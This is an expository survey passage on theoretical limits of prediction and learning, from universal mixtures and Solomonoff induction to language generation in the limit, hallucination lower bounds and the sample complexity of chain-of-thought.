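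The result can fail when the source lies outside C and the predictor only has to compete with the best member of C. Ryabko shows that every mixture over C may then have regret that grows in proportion to time, even though some other predictor keeps its average regret near zero. For example, suppose that for each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, C contains a predictor that gives probability 1/2 to the next bit of that sequence and 1/2 to a third symbol, 2, which never occurs. On any binary stream, the best predictor in C loses 1 bit per step. So does a predictor outside C that gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each. A mixture over C gives half of its probability to the symbol 2 and divides the rest among the sequences that still fit, so it loses about 2 bits per step on almost every stream of coin tosses.

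Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a family large enough to contain the true source, even if the loss then cannot go to zero. This advice is hard to follow for share prices or text, where nobody can describe such a family. He also offers a compromise, in which the source may lie outside C but some member of C must have a loss that goes to zero on it. A mixture can then achieve this too, although the theorem gives no rate.

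### Learning wherever learning is possible

Ryabko's theorems start from a chosen family of sources. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) asked what a learner can achieve if we assume only that success is possible. In his setting, items arrive from any random process, and a fixed unknown rule labels them without noise. A learner succeeds on a process if its long-run average loss goes to zero for *every* rule. Hanneke calls a learner *optimistically universal* if it succeeds on every process on which any learner succeeds.

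For some processes, no learner succeeds on every labeling. If the item at step t is the number t, no item ever repeats, so the labels can form any stream of bits, including the one in which every bit is the opposite of the learner's prediction. But a learner can succeed by memorizing each item's label if the process keeps returning to the same ten items.

Hanneke proves that no optimistically universal learner exists for items such as real numbers if the learner must fix its predictor after n training examples. One does exist if the learner can keep adjusting its predictor to the new items it meets, without seeing their labels. Learning is possible on the same processes in both cases. The condition is that, however one divides the items into numbered regions, the long-run share of time the process spends in regions numbered above k goes to zero as k grows. All stationary processes satisfy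 this condition.

An online learner sees each label after predicting it, so it can succeed on more processes than a predictor that stops learning after the first n steps. Suppose item 0 appears once, item 1 twice, item 2 four times, item 3 eight times and so on. A million steps contain only 20 different items, so an online learner that memorizes labels makes at most 20 mistakes. The predictor that stops learning will spend nearly all its time on items it has never seen.

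Hanneke left open whether an optimistically universal learner exists in the online case and whether his conjecture about which processes allow online learning is true. Blanchard (2022) showed in *Universal Online Learning* that the answer to both questions is yes. Online learning is possible exactly when, for every division of the items into countably many regions, the number of regions visited in T steps grows more slowly than T. The condition is necessary because the learner may have no information about the labels in a region it hasn't visited. If a process enters a new region in a tenth of all steps, and coin tosses decide the labels there, the learner is wrong in about half of those steps.

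Blanchard's learner slightly modifies the one-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest stored item. The learner deletes a stored item once that item has been the nearest neighbour twice. Without the deletion, the rule fails on some processes that other learners can handle, because a few misleading items are repeatedly the nearest neighbours.

These results require noiseless labels and a limit on the loss from a single mistake. Without that limit, learning is possible only on processes that visit finitely many different items. Hanneke also proves that no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process allows learning, so users have to assume that it does. An optimistically universal learner is optimal only among learners that must work for every rule. On the process 1, 2, 3, …, no learner works for every rule, but one that labels only the even numbers 1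 makes no mistakes if that is the true rule.

Later work restricts both the rules and the process. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) studies which classes H have an optimistically universal learner. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* reports that Hanneke and Wang have fully answered this question for two labels.

### How common is failure?

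The opposite-bit construction gives one bad stream for each predictor. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) compares the streams on which a method fails with those on which it succeeds, using five models of learning. In the first two, the learner predicts the bits themselves, and in the other three it forecasts the probabilities of a random source.

| Model | Success means | Where one method succeeds |
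|---|---|---|
| Next value | every prediction is right from some step on | countably many sequences |
| Weak next value | the long-run share of mistakes is zero | an uncountable but meagre set of sequences |
| Strong next chance | forecasts for all future events approach the true chances | an uncountable but meagre set of sources |
| Next chance | forecasts for the next bit approach the true chance | an uncountable but meagre set of sources |
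| Weak next chance | the same, except at steps whose long-run share is zero | an uncountable but meagre set of sources |

Belot also treats versions of each model in which the learner, or both the learner and the source, must be computable.

The result in the first row has a short proof. Once a predictor has made its last mistake, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each sequence it learns is therefore determined by the finite string of bits up to that mistake, and there are only countably many such strings. If rare mistakes are allowed, a predictor succeeds on uncountably many sequences. For example, the predictor that always predicts 1 succeeds on any sequence of ones with arbitrary bits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

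Topologists call a negligible set "meagre", which can be defined through a game. Two players take turns adding a finite block of bits to a growing string. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player can always keep the resulting infinite sequence out of it. For the weak next-value model, the second player doubles the string's length on each turn, making every new bit the opposite of the prediction. After each of these turns, at least half of the predictions so far are wrong, so the share of mistakes cannot go to zero.

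Belot also proves that there is no best method. Every predictor has an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite bit and succeeds on none of the same sequences. For forecasters, the twin gives 90% to whichever bit the original gives the lower probability. Their forecasts always differ by at least 0.4, so they cannot both be near the truth. In the next-value model, one can also improve any predictor by adding a list of sequences. The new predictor switches between the old one and the list whenever it makes a mistake, and it learns every sequence on the list as well as every sequence the old one could learn.

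He concludes that choosing a method is a bet about the world. In the next-value model, a predictor can predict that patterns will continue, and its counterpart can predict that they will break. The sets of sequences on which the two succeed have the same size and topological structure. Someone who prefers the first predictor needs a reason from outside the theorem, as with Wolpert's average over all labellings.

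Belot calls the failures "incomparably more common" than the successes in a topological sense, not a probabilistic one. The sequences in which half of the bits are ones in the long run form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. One of Belot's proofs uses the general fact that, for any source, some meagre set of sequences has probability 1. He acknowledges that his results for random sources depend on the choice of topology and might change under another reasonable one. In the topology he uses, the stationary sources form a meagre set, since an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can destroy stationarity. Boris Ryabko's mixture can therefore have the best possible average loss on every stationary ergodic source and still fail on almost all sources in Belot's sense.

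## Predicting computable sequences

A predictor can succeed by assuming only that some program generates the sequence, without knowing which one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor whose total error is finite on every computable source, meaning every random process whose probabilities a program can calculate. Hutter points out that all currently valid physical theories describe sources of this kind. However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, and no computable predictor has the same guarantee.

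### Solomonoff's prior

Let U be a universal machine, a computer that can run every program. It reads its program one bit at a time and prints its output one bit at a time, without ever erasing anything. Solomonoff's prior, which Lattimore and Hutter applied to labellings, gives a string x the weight

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that make U print x

Here |p| is the number of bits U has read by the time it prints the last bit of x. The output may continue after that. If fair coin tosses supply the program, M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. After seeing x, the predictor gives a 1 the probability

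M(x1) / M(x)

where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose the stream so far is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 20 bits long and alternates forever, while the other is 30 bits long and prints only 1s from here on. The first program has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the predictor gives a 99.9% probability that the next bit is 0. The real sum includes infinitely many programs that fit. Some of them never print another bit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1.

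Wolpert's average over labellings is equivalent to choosing each bit of the data by a coin toss, which gives every 1,000-bit string a probability of 2^(−1000). Solomonoff instead chooses each bit of the program by a coin toss, so a 1,000-bit string that a 50-bit program can produce gets a probability of at least 2^(−50). Hutter notes that this change is enough to avoid the no-free-lunch conclusion.

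### A finite total error

If a 1,000-bit program prints the whole stream, M gives every initial part of the stream a weight of at least 2^(−1000), so the predictor's total log loss never exceeds 1,000 bits. If the predictor guesses each bit by naming the more likely one, each mistake adds at least one bit of log loss, so it makes at most 1,000 mistakes. Trying programs in order of length, as in the list method of the first section, could lead to nearly 2^1000 mistakes.

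For random sources, let μ be a computable source and K(μ) its complexity, the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities.

1. One way to produce a sample from μ on U is to supply the program for μ, a fixed routine that turns coin tosses into samples, and then the coin tosses. Random input starts with the program for μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)). Leaving aside a constant factor for the routine, every string x therefore satisfies M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). In this sense M *dominates* every computable source.
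2. The total log loss of M therefore exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits on every string, however long. In natural logarithms this is K(μ) ln 2.
3. The expected excess is a sum with one term for each step. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result on log loss, each term is at least twice the expected squared difference between M's probability of a 1 and the true probability.
4. Dividing by two, the expected squared errors over the whole infinite stream add up to at most

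K(μ) ln 2 / 2

plus a constant that does not depend on μ. For a 1,000-bit source, the main term is 347. Hutter's version of the bound adds the squared errors for both symbols, which doubles the figure to 693.

The expected number of steps at which the forecast is off by more than ten percentage points is thus at most 347/0.01, or about 34,700. These steps can come at any time, but with probability 1 the error goes to zero. The source does not have to be stationary. The hidden-counter construction of the previous section also works against Solomonoff's predictor, but the source it produces is not computable.

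No other predictor could do much better across all these sources. For example, each stream of 1,000 arbitrary bits followed by zeros forever has a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits, but every predictor makes at least 500 mistakes on average over all such streams.

### The choice of machine

The prior depends on U because program lengths depend on the language. If translating between two machines takes 500 bits, switching from one to the other adds at most 173 to the error bound, but it can change the predictor's forecasts from a short record.

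For example, we can build a machine that prints 01010101 followed by 1s forever if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program on U. This machine is also universal, but a predictor based on it gives the next bit after 01010101 a high probability of being 1. The only difference in its error bound is a slightly larger constant. Agents built on the same prior, covered in a later section, have the same problem.

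*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) proves that the weights need not be 2^(−|p|). Any computable way of choosing random programs gives the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, provided that every finite program has a positive probability and that this probability goes to zero as the program is extended.

*Universal prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) concludes that Solomonoff's method does not justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, though supporters of the method often claim it does. The theorem on weights gives one reason to agree. Many different weightings lead to universal predictors, so the error bound does not single out the one that favours short programs.

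### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define, by a formal rule, how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Hilary Putnam took the aim to be a universal learning machine and offered a proof in 1963 that no such machine can exist. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, restates the proof for predictors that give probabilities. It concerns two conditions:

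- The predictor eventually detects every computable pattern.
- The predictor is itself computable.

No predictor meets both. If a program computes the forecasts, another program can use it to print the opposite-bit stream of the previous section, which always chooses a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program may be unable to tell whether a probability is exactly 1/2, but it can estimate the probability closely enough to keep the predictor from doing noticeably better than chance. The stream is therefore computable, but the forecasts never approach the correct bits.

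The predictor loses about one bit or more at every step, while the program that prints the stream would lose nothing. A more successful predictor need not be slower. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a predictor that confidently forecasts the opposite of the original's predictions takes about the same computing time.

Putnam's argument also proves that Solomonoff's predictor is not computable. If it were, the sequence formed by always taking the opposite of its predicted bit would be computable too, and the predictor's total error on that sequence would be infinite, contrary to the bound. The predictor is uncomputable directly because of the halting problem. Running more programs for longer finds more that print x, so the estimate of M(x) rises toward the true value, but there is no general way to compute how much weight belongs to programs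 that will print x but have not done so yet.

### Sterkenburg's analysis

Sterkenburg distinguishes two things that a universal predictor might offer. The first is *reliability*, which means that its forecasts approach the true chances on every computable source. Reliability is useful only if the world is computable, and Sterkenburg considers that assumption hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Schervish, who remarked that nature, as far as he knew, does not share the computational limits of statisticians.

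Alternatively, the predictor could be *optimal*, meaning never much worse than any computable predictor. The assumption is then about people instead of nature, namely that the methods they can develop are all computable, which is plausible. By the mixture bound of the previous section, a mixture of all computable predictors is optimal in this sense for total log loss on every sequence, computable or not.

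However, the mixture is not computable, so it is not a method people can build. Limiting its competitors to computable predictors also excludes the mixture itself, which is the predictor that performs best.

Leonid Levin proposed a repair around 1970. No program can list all and only the computable sources, but a program can list a larger collection, which includes sources that may stop producing bits and whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The mixture of all these sources belongs to the collection and agrees with M up to a constant factor. Levin's mixture therefore avoids Putnam's argument for the probabilities of whole strings.

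Sterkenburg concludes that a generalized form of the argument still defeats the repair. The problem reappears when we turn the weights of strings into forecasts, because a forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). A program's estimates of both numbers keep rising, so its estimate of the ratio can go up and down. The estimates eventually settle, but the program cannot determine how close they are at any point. If we accept such procedures as predictors, one of them can predict the opposite-bit stream for M, so M is no longer optimal among them.

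This objection to calling Solomonoff's rule a universal *method* seems right. But it doesn't affect the error bound or the comparison with computable predictors, so M can still serve as a standard for judging methods that computers can run.

### How complex a general predictor must be

A weaker goal is a computable predictor that learns every *simple* computable sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied how complex such a predictor must be. His predictors are programs that always output a prediction for the next bit and have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of its shortest program. All comparisons below hold up to a constant that depends on the universal machine.

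A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. The one that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that ends in zeros, even if it begins with a million patternless bits. Learning *all* sequences up to a given complexity n is harder. Legg proves that some predictor does it with a complexity of at most

n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1)

or 1,021 bits for n = 1,000. This predictor contains one large number h, which counts the programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, and then follows one that agrees with the stream so far. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever get that far. A finite number of observations then identifies the right sequence. Legg's proof shows that h exists, but no general procedure can calculate it, because doing so would require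 solving the halting problem.

Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. A program that outputs the opposite of each of the predictor's predictions is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor. If the predictor were much simpler than n, it would have to learn the program's output, but it gets every bit of that output wrong.

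Some individual sequences are just as demanding. For every n, there is a computable sequence, with complexity between n and about n + 2 log₂(n), that no predictor with complexity much below n can learn. Observing more of the sequence would not give such a predictor the information it lacks.

Another theorem makes these limits much less important in practice. One fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence, however complex, that some program prints fast enough, meaning that from some point on the program needs fewer than 2^n steps to reach bit n. After n bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and follows the first that agrees with the data. Legg notes that a faster-growing computable limit, such as 2^(2^n), would also work. This does not contradict Putnam, because the predictor is so slow that computing the sequence made by reversing each of its predictions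 exceeds the time limit.

This theorem requires a limit on computing time but not on complexity. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore impossible to compute in practice. But the simple predictor is equally impractical. After 50 bits it may need as many as 2^102 steps, which would take a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second about 160,000 years.

Legg's last theorem applies to any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". It states that beyond some value of n, the system proves no true statement of this form, although there are infinitely many. Otherwise, a program could search through all proofs in the system for such a statement about a given large n and return the predictor it finds. The program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log₂(n) bits to specify n, so for large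 n it would be a much shorter description of a powerful predictor than the lower bound allows. The argument also requires that the system prove no false statements of this kind, which consistency alone does not guarantee.

Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine. He infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem still allows proofs of weaker claims. For instance, Legg proves that a predictor learns every sequence computable within a certain time.

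### Networks trained on the output of random programs

M has computable approximations. If U runs only programs up to a certain length, each for a limited number of steps, the sum becomes finite and approaches M as both limits rise. Calculating even this sum for every forecast would take far too long, so Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate it.

Grau-Moya and colleagues repeatedly drew a random program, ran it, and trained a network to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. The forecasts with the lowest average log loss under this procedure come from a mixture of all the programs, in which each program counts according to how often it is drawn and how well it fits the output so far. If training found this minimum, the network, with its weights fixed, would make the same forecasts on a new sequence as the reduced version of Solomonoff's predictor.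 They acknowledge that this conclusion is nearly a tautology, because it assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

The researchers used a minimal programming language with seven instructions. Programs ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The researchers compared five kinds of network in three sizes. The networks included transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. Each network trained on batches totalling 64 million sequences.

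They trained other networks on two kinds of data. The first came from random binary sources in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. For these sources, an algorithm called context tree weighting calculates the exact mixture, so they could check the networks' forecasts against the best possible ones. The second consisted of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string.

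On the random sources, the largest transformers matched the exact algorithm and the largest LSTMs came very close. This is the strongest result, because the ideal forecasts are known. On program output, larger networks did better, and all of them had a lower loss than a bound calculated from shortened versions of the programs that generated the data. But the researchers describe that bound as loose. The ideal predictor's loss could be well below it, so the comparison does not show how close the networks are to the ideal.

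The tests for generality gave weaker results. The researchers report a "small increase in accuracy" on the 15 tasks for transformers trained only on program output. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, transformers failed while LSTMs performed better. Context tree weighting works at any length, so a network can match an exact algorithm on data like its training data without having learned a procedure that works beyond it.

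*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) followed a similar plan, training a transformer on the output of random computations and testing it on six simple datasets without further training. It reports that such training can be useful before the real data is known.

### Language models as approximations

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* and extend the argument to large language models. They suggest that human text contains the output of so many different processes that a model trained to predict it approaches a universal predictor. Part of their evidence comes from compression. Any predictor can be used as a compressor, and a lower log loss means a smaller file. The table shows results by Delétang and colleagues as percentages of the original size. Both networks were trained only on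 text.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The small transformer more than doubles the size of images and speech, while Chinchilla compresses them better than the specialized formats do. Something in the larger model clearly transfers to data unlike text. But these figures leave out the size of the model. When it is included, Chinchilla's compressed images take up about 140 times as much space as the originals.

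*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison with Solomonoff. Compression results cannot settle the dispute, because a predictor can compress well without weighting programs by length. For example, context tree weighting compresses well on the sources it was designed for, but it considers only a narrow family of programs. Genewein and colleagues also cite Falck and colleagues' finding that leading language models systematically violate a condition that exact Bayesian predictors must satisfy when the order of the data does not matter. They attribute the violations to the gap between an ideal predictor and a finite model, and add that the theory guarantees nothing for data outside the training distribution.

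*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how far the ideal predictor's guarantees hold for learned approximations. The main guarantee is that total excess loss stays bounded. On a 1,000-bit source, the ideal predictor's excess stays near 1,000 bits however long the sequence. A network loses this guarantee if its log loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by even a small constant average. At 0.01 bits per symbol, the gap reaches 10,000 bits after a million symbols and keeps growing.

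Grau-Moya and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's method. Putnam's argument shows that, strictly, they do not, since a trained network is a computable predictor and has its own opposite-bit stream. Legg's lower bound also applies, and adding weights does not get around it. When training uses only program-generated data and pseudo-random numbers, the code, its settings and the random seed determine every weight and so completely describe the network. The network's complexity therefore exceeds their combined length by at most a constant.

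## Learning and generating language

For many collections of languages, no learner can work out from example sentences which language they come from. But for any list of candidate languages, a learner can eventually produce new, correct sentences of the language the examples come from.

In this theory a language is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. An opponent picks a language K from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every string of K must eventually appear. The learner sees no strings outside K and gets no feedback on its answers.

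### Gold's theorem

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees strings from an unknown language and, after each one, guesses which language in a given collection they come from. The learner succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on. Gold proved that no learner succeeds on every language in a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

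Let the strings of the infinite language be s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.

1. The opponent reveals s₁ over and over. If this went on forever, the language would be {s₁}, so a successful learner must at some point guess {s₁}.
2. The opponent then reveals s₂ and repeats it until the learner guesses {s₁, s₂}, and continues in the same way with s₃, s₄ and the rest.
3. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, so that language is a correct answer. But the learner has guessed a finite language infinitely often, so it never settles on the right one.

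The proof puts no limit on the learner's computing power and does not depend on finite languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) give a version in *Language Generation in the Limit* where the strings are integers and the collection includes "all integers", "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on. The opponent counts upwards from −1 until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then reveals −2 and continues counting until the learner guesses "from −2 up".

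In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification. Every language L in the collection must have a *telltale*, a finite set of strings from L that is not contained in any language in the collection that is a proper subset of L. The learner can then guess the first language on its list that contains every string so far and whose telltale has fully appeared. A language that lacks some string of the target language K is ruled out when that string appears. A language that properly contains K never qualifies, because its telltale would have to lie within K, which the condition forbids. If the learner is a program, it also needs a way to list the strings of each telltale. Gold's collection violates the condition because every finite set of strings from the infinite language is itself a language in the collection.

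### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept the opponent but changed the task. After each revealed string, the learner outputs a string, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to K and has not yet appeared. They assume all the languages are infinite, since the learner would otherwise run out of new strings. They prove that one algorithm succeeds for every collection that can be written as a list L₁, L₂, L₃, …, provided it can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list.

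Sometimes this is easy. If the collection consists of arithmetic progressions and the learner has seen 5 and 8, then 11, 14 and 17 must belong to K, whether or not K also extends downwards. A new string is safe if it belongs to every language that fits the data. But if each language is a progression plus an arbitrary finite set of exceptions, no new string is safe, because everything seen so far may be an exception. A general method must therefore sometimes output strings that might not belong to K.

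Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language *critical* if it fits the data and lies inside every earlier language on the list that fits. At step t, their method considers the first t languages, finds the last critical one and outputs its first unseen string. Generating from the first language that fits would fail if a larger language containing K came before K, because no string of K could rule out the larger language.

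Suppose L₁ is all positive whole numbers, L₂ the multiples of 3, and L₃ the even numbers. The true language is L₃, and the opponent starts with 6, 12, 18 and 4.

| Step | Revealed | Languages that fit | Critical | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | L₁ | L₁ | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 12 | L₁, L₂ | L₁, L₂ | 3 (wrong) |
| 3 | 18 | L₁, L₂, L₃ | L₁, L₂ | 3 (wrong) |
| 4 | 4 | L₁, L₃ | L₁, L₃ | 2 (right) |

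At step 3, L₃ fits the data but is not critical, because it is not a subset of L₂. The number 4 eliminates L₂, and from then on every output is even. A learner that generated from the first language that fits would have stayed with L₁ and output 1 forever.

The method works on longer lists for the same reason. Each language listed before K that lacks some string of K eventually drops out. The earlier languages that remain all contain K, so K becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical language further down the list lies inside K, so its strings are valid too. The learner never has to identify K. To compare infinite languages, the algorithm checks longer and longer finite parts of them, which only requires testing whether a given string belongs to a given language.

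The collection must be countable. If it contained every infinite set of strings, the opponent could defeat any generator by never revealing a string that the generator had already proposed. If the generator is computable and the opponent reveals strings from shortest to longest, alphabetically within each length, the resulting language is also computable. Therefore, no computable generator succeeds on all computable languages, just as Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. This is compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem because the theorem takes the answers to membership questions as given, and no program can answer them for a list of all infinite computable languages.

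### How soon the outputs become valid

The general theorem does not limit how many strings the generator may need to see before it is always right. For a finite collection, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a number of different strings fixed in advance is enough. If m is the size of the largest finite overlap among any group of languages in the collection, then after m + 1 different strings, the languages that still fit must have an infinite overlap, and the generator can draw from it. In the three-language example, the multiples of 6 belong to every language, so a generator could be right from the start by choosing only from those.

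No fixed number of examples guarantees identification, even with only two candidate languages. If the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", any number of even-length examples fits both.

For an infinite list of languages, an intermediate guarantee is possible, in which the number of strings needed depends on K but not on the order in which they appear. Given n different strings, the generator finds the longest initial part of the list, up to n languages, in which the languages containing all n strings have an infinite overlap, and draws from that overlap. Once n is large enough, that part includes K. This method requires knowing whether an overlap is infinite, which no finite number of membership questions can settle. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports Charikar and Pabbaraju's proof that no generator can achieve this kind of guarantee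 with membership questions alone.

### Validity against breadth

A generator can become valid by narrowing what it produces. In the example, if the true language were L₁ and the opponent revealed only even numbers for a long time, the method would keep producing even numbers. With an infinite list, it may keep moving to sparser parts of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early mistakes to hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible falsehoods, and the later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model reproduces only a small part of the variety in its data. They asked whether every generator must give up variety to become valid.

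Full coverage is as hard as identification. Suppose that at each step the generator has a definite set of possible outputs and that, from some point on, this set and the strings already revealed together make up exactly K. Naming the first language on the list that matches this combined set would then solve Gold's problem. Full coverage is therefore impossible whenever Angluin's condition fails. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved this impossibility for a large family of language models.

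A generator can cover a larger or smaller part of a language. One that produces all the multiples of 6 and nothing else, for example, covers a third of the even numbers. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) also allows a certain rate of invalid outputs to continue forever. It proves that for every level of coverage and every error rate, some collection permits generation at those levels but not at any stricter ones. Which combinations of coverage and error rate are achievable therefore depends on the collection. When a generator can cover more of the language by allowing a higher error rate is still an open question.

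### From generation to classification

A language model trained on a finite sample has to match the probabilities of its training text, not just eventually produce some valid strings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on such a model's errors from a binary classification problem.

The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible strings, divided into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. The training distribution p produces only valid strings. The model is another distribution q over the same strings, and its error rate is the total probability that q assigns to E.

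The classification problem is to decide whether a string is valid. Half the test items come from p, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly from E. To use the model as a classifier, one accepts a string as valid if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

(model's error rate) ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probabilities that q and p give to the accepted strings.

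The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately.

1. An accepted error has probability 1/(2|E|) in the classification problem but more than 1/|E| under the model. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classification error.
2. A rejected valid string has half its training probability in the classification problem. The total training probability of all rejected strings is at most δ above what the model gives them. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's share, since each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to errors.

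Training tends to make δ small, because if the model gave the accepted strings too much or too little probability in total, rescaling their probabilities would lower the log loss that training minimizes. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense.

When the model responds to prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so this term lowers the bound by about half a percentage point. If the classification error is 20% and δ is one percentage point, at least 38% of the model's answers are false.

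Birthdays also show where classification must fail, because they follow no pattern. If the training data do not contain a person's birthday, one might as well choose the date at random after training, just as the labels of unseen items stay open in the no-free-lunch proof. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once. With N training examples and 99% probability,

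(error rate) ≥ (singleton rate) − 2/(fewest wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In summary, they say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from this training should get at least 20% wrong. The guaranteed minimum error is lower at moderate sizes, where even with δ = 0 it is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million. The bound is nearly tight for large N, since they also describe a calibrated learner whose error would be at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples.

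The correction |V|/|E| makes the bound useless for true-or-false questions, where there is only one wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for prompts with exactly one valid answer among at least C choices, without the option to abstain:

(error rate) ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × (lowest classification error in the model family)

This result does not assume that the model is calibrated. For example, a model that sees only the last two words of a prompt cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If the two prompts are equally common and the model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it errs at least half the time.

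### When abstaining avoids the errors

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, if that counts as a valid answer. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a system with a database and a calculator that answers a fixed set of questions and abstains on all others. Neither model contradicts the inequality, because a model without errors can have a large δ. For facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model must answer about as often as its training data contain an answer rather than an abstention, even when it has to guess. To avoid errors, it must abstain more often than that.

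Hallucination is therefore not inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues say so explicitly. They attribute much of its persistence after further training to the way tests are scored. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays on average exactly when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. (For t = 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper says 2.)

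### Generating step by step

Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and they often write out intermediate steps before an answer. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, studied how many examples a learner needs for such a process. A rule f reads a string and outputs the next token, which is then appended to the string. After T repetitions, the last token is the answer. The learner knows that f belongs to a class F, and it sees independent prompts from one fixed source. With two possible tokens, 0 and 1, the number of examples depends on the VC dimension d of F and on what the training data contain:

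| Training data | Worst-case growth |
|---|---|
| Prompts and final answers | dT |
| All T tokens, using any rule that reproduces them | d log T |
| All T tokens, using the best learner | d |

Joshi and colleagues proved the upper bounds in the first two rows by counting. When the learner sees only final answers, the intermediate tokens could be almost anything, so the answers to m prompts may depend on f's outputs on as many as m × 2^T strings. When it sees every token, only mT strings matter. For d = 10, m = 100 and T = 20, Sauer's lemma shows that the rules can produce at most 2^248 patterns of final answers. This bound is useless because 100 yes-or-no answers have only 2^100 possible patterns. For complete traces, the lemma allows at most 2^91 patterns of right and wrong across the prompts, which is a real restriction because it is below 2^100.

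The factor T is sometimes unavoidable. For every d and T, Joshi and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension d on which any learner that sees fewer than dT/2 final answers can have an error of at least 1/4, with probability at least 0.8. But a finite class never needs more than about log|F| examples, however large T is, because each f gives only one answer to each prompt. For a class with a finite Littlestone dimension, that dimension times log T examples are enough.

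Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, showed that when the learner sees only final answers, sample complexity can grow at practically any rate between constant and linear in T, including √T, depending on the class. Classes therefore don't divide simply into easy and hard. They also proved that no dimension can both identify the classes with slower than linear growth and bound that growth. Such a dimension would supply one bound for each of its values 1, 2, 3 and so on, but some class grows more slowly than linearly and still eventually exceeds each of these bounds.

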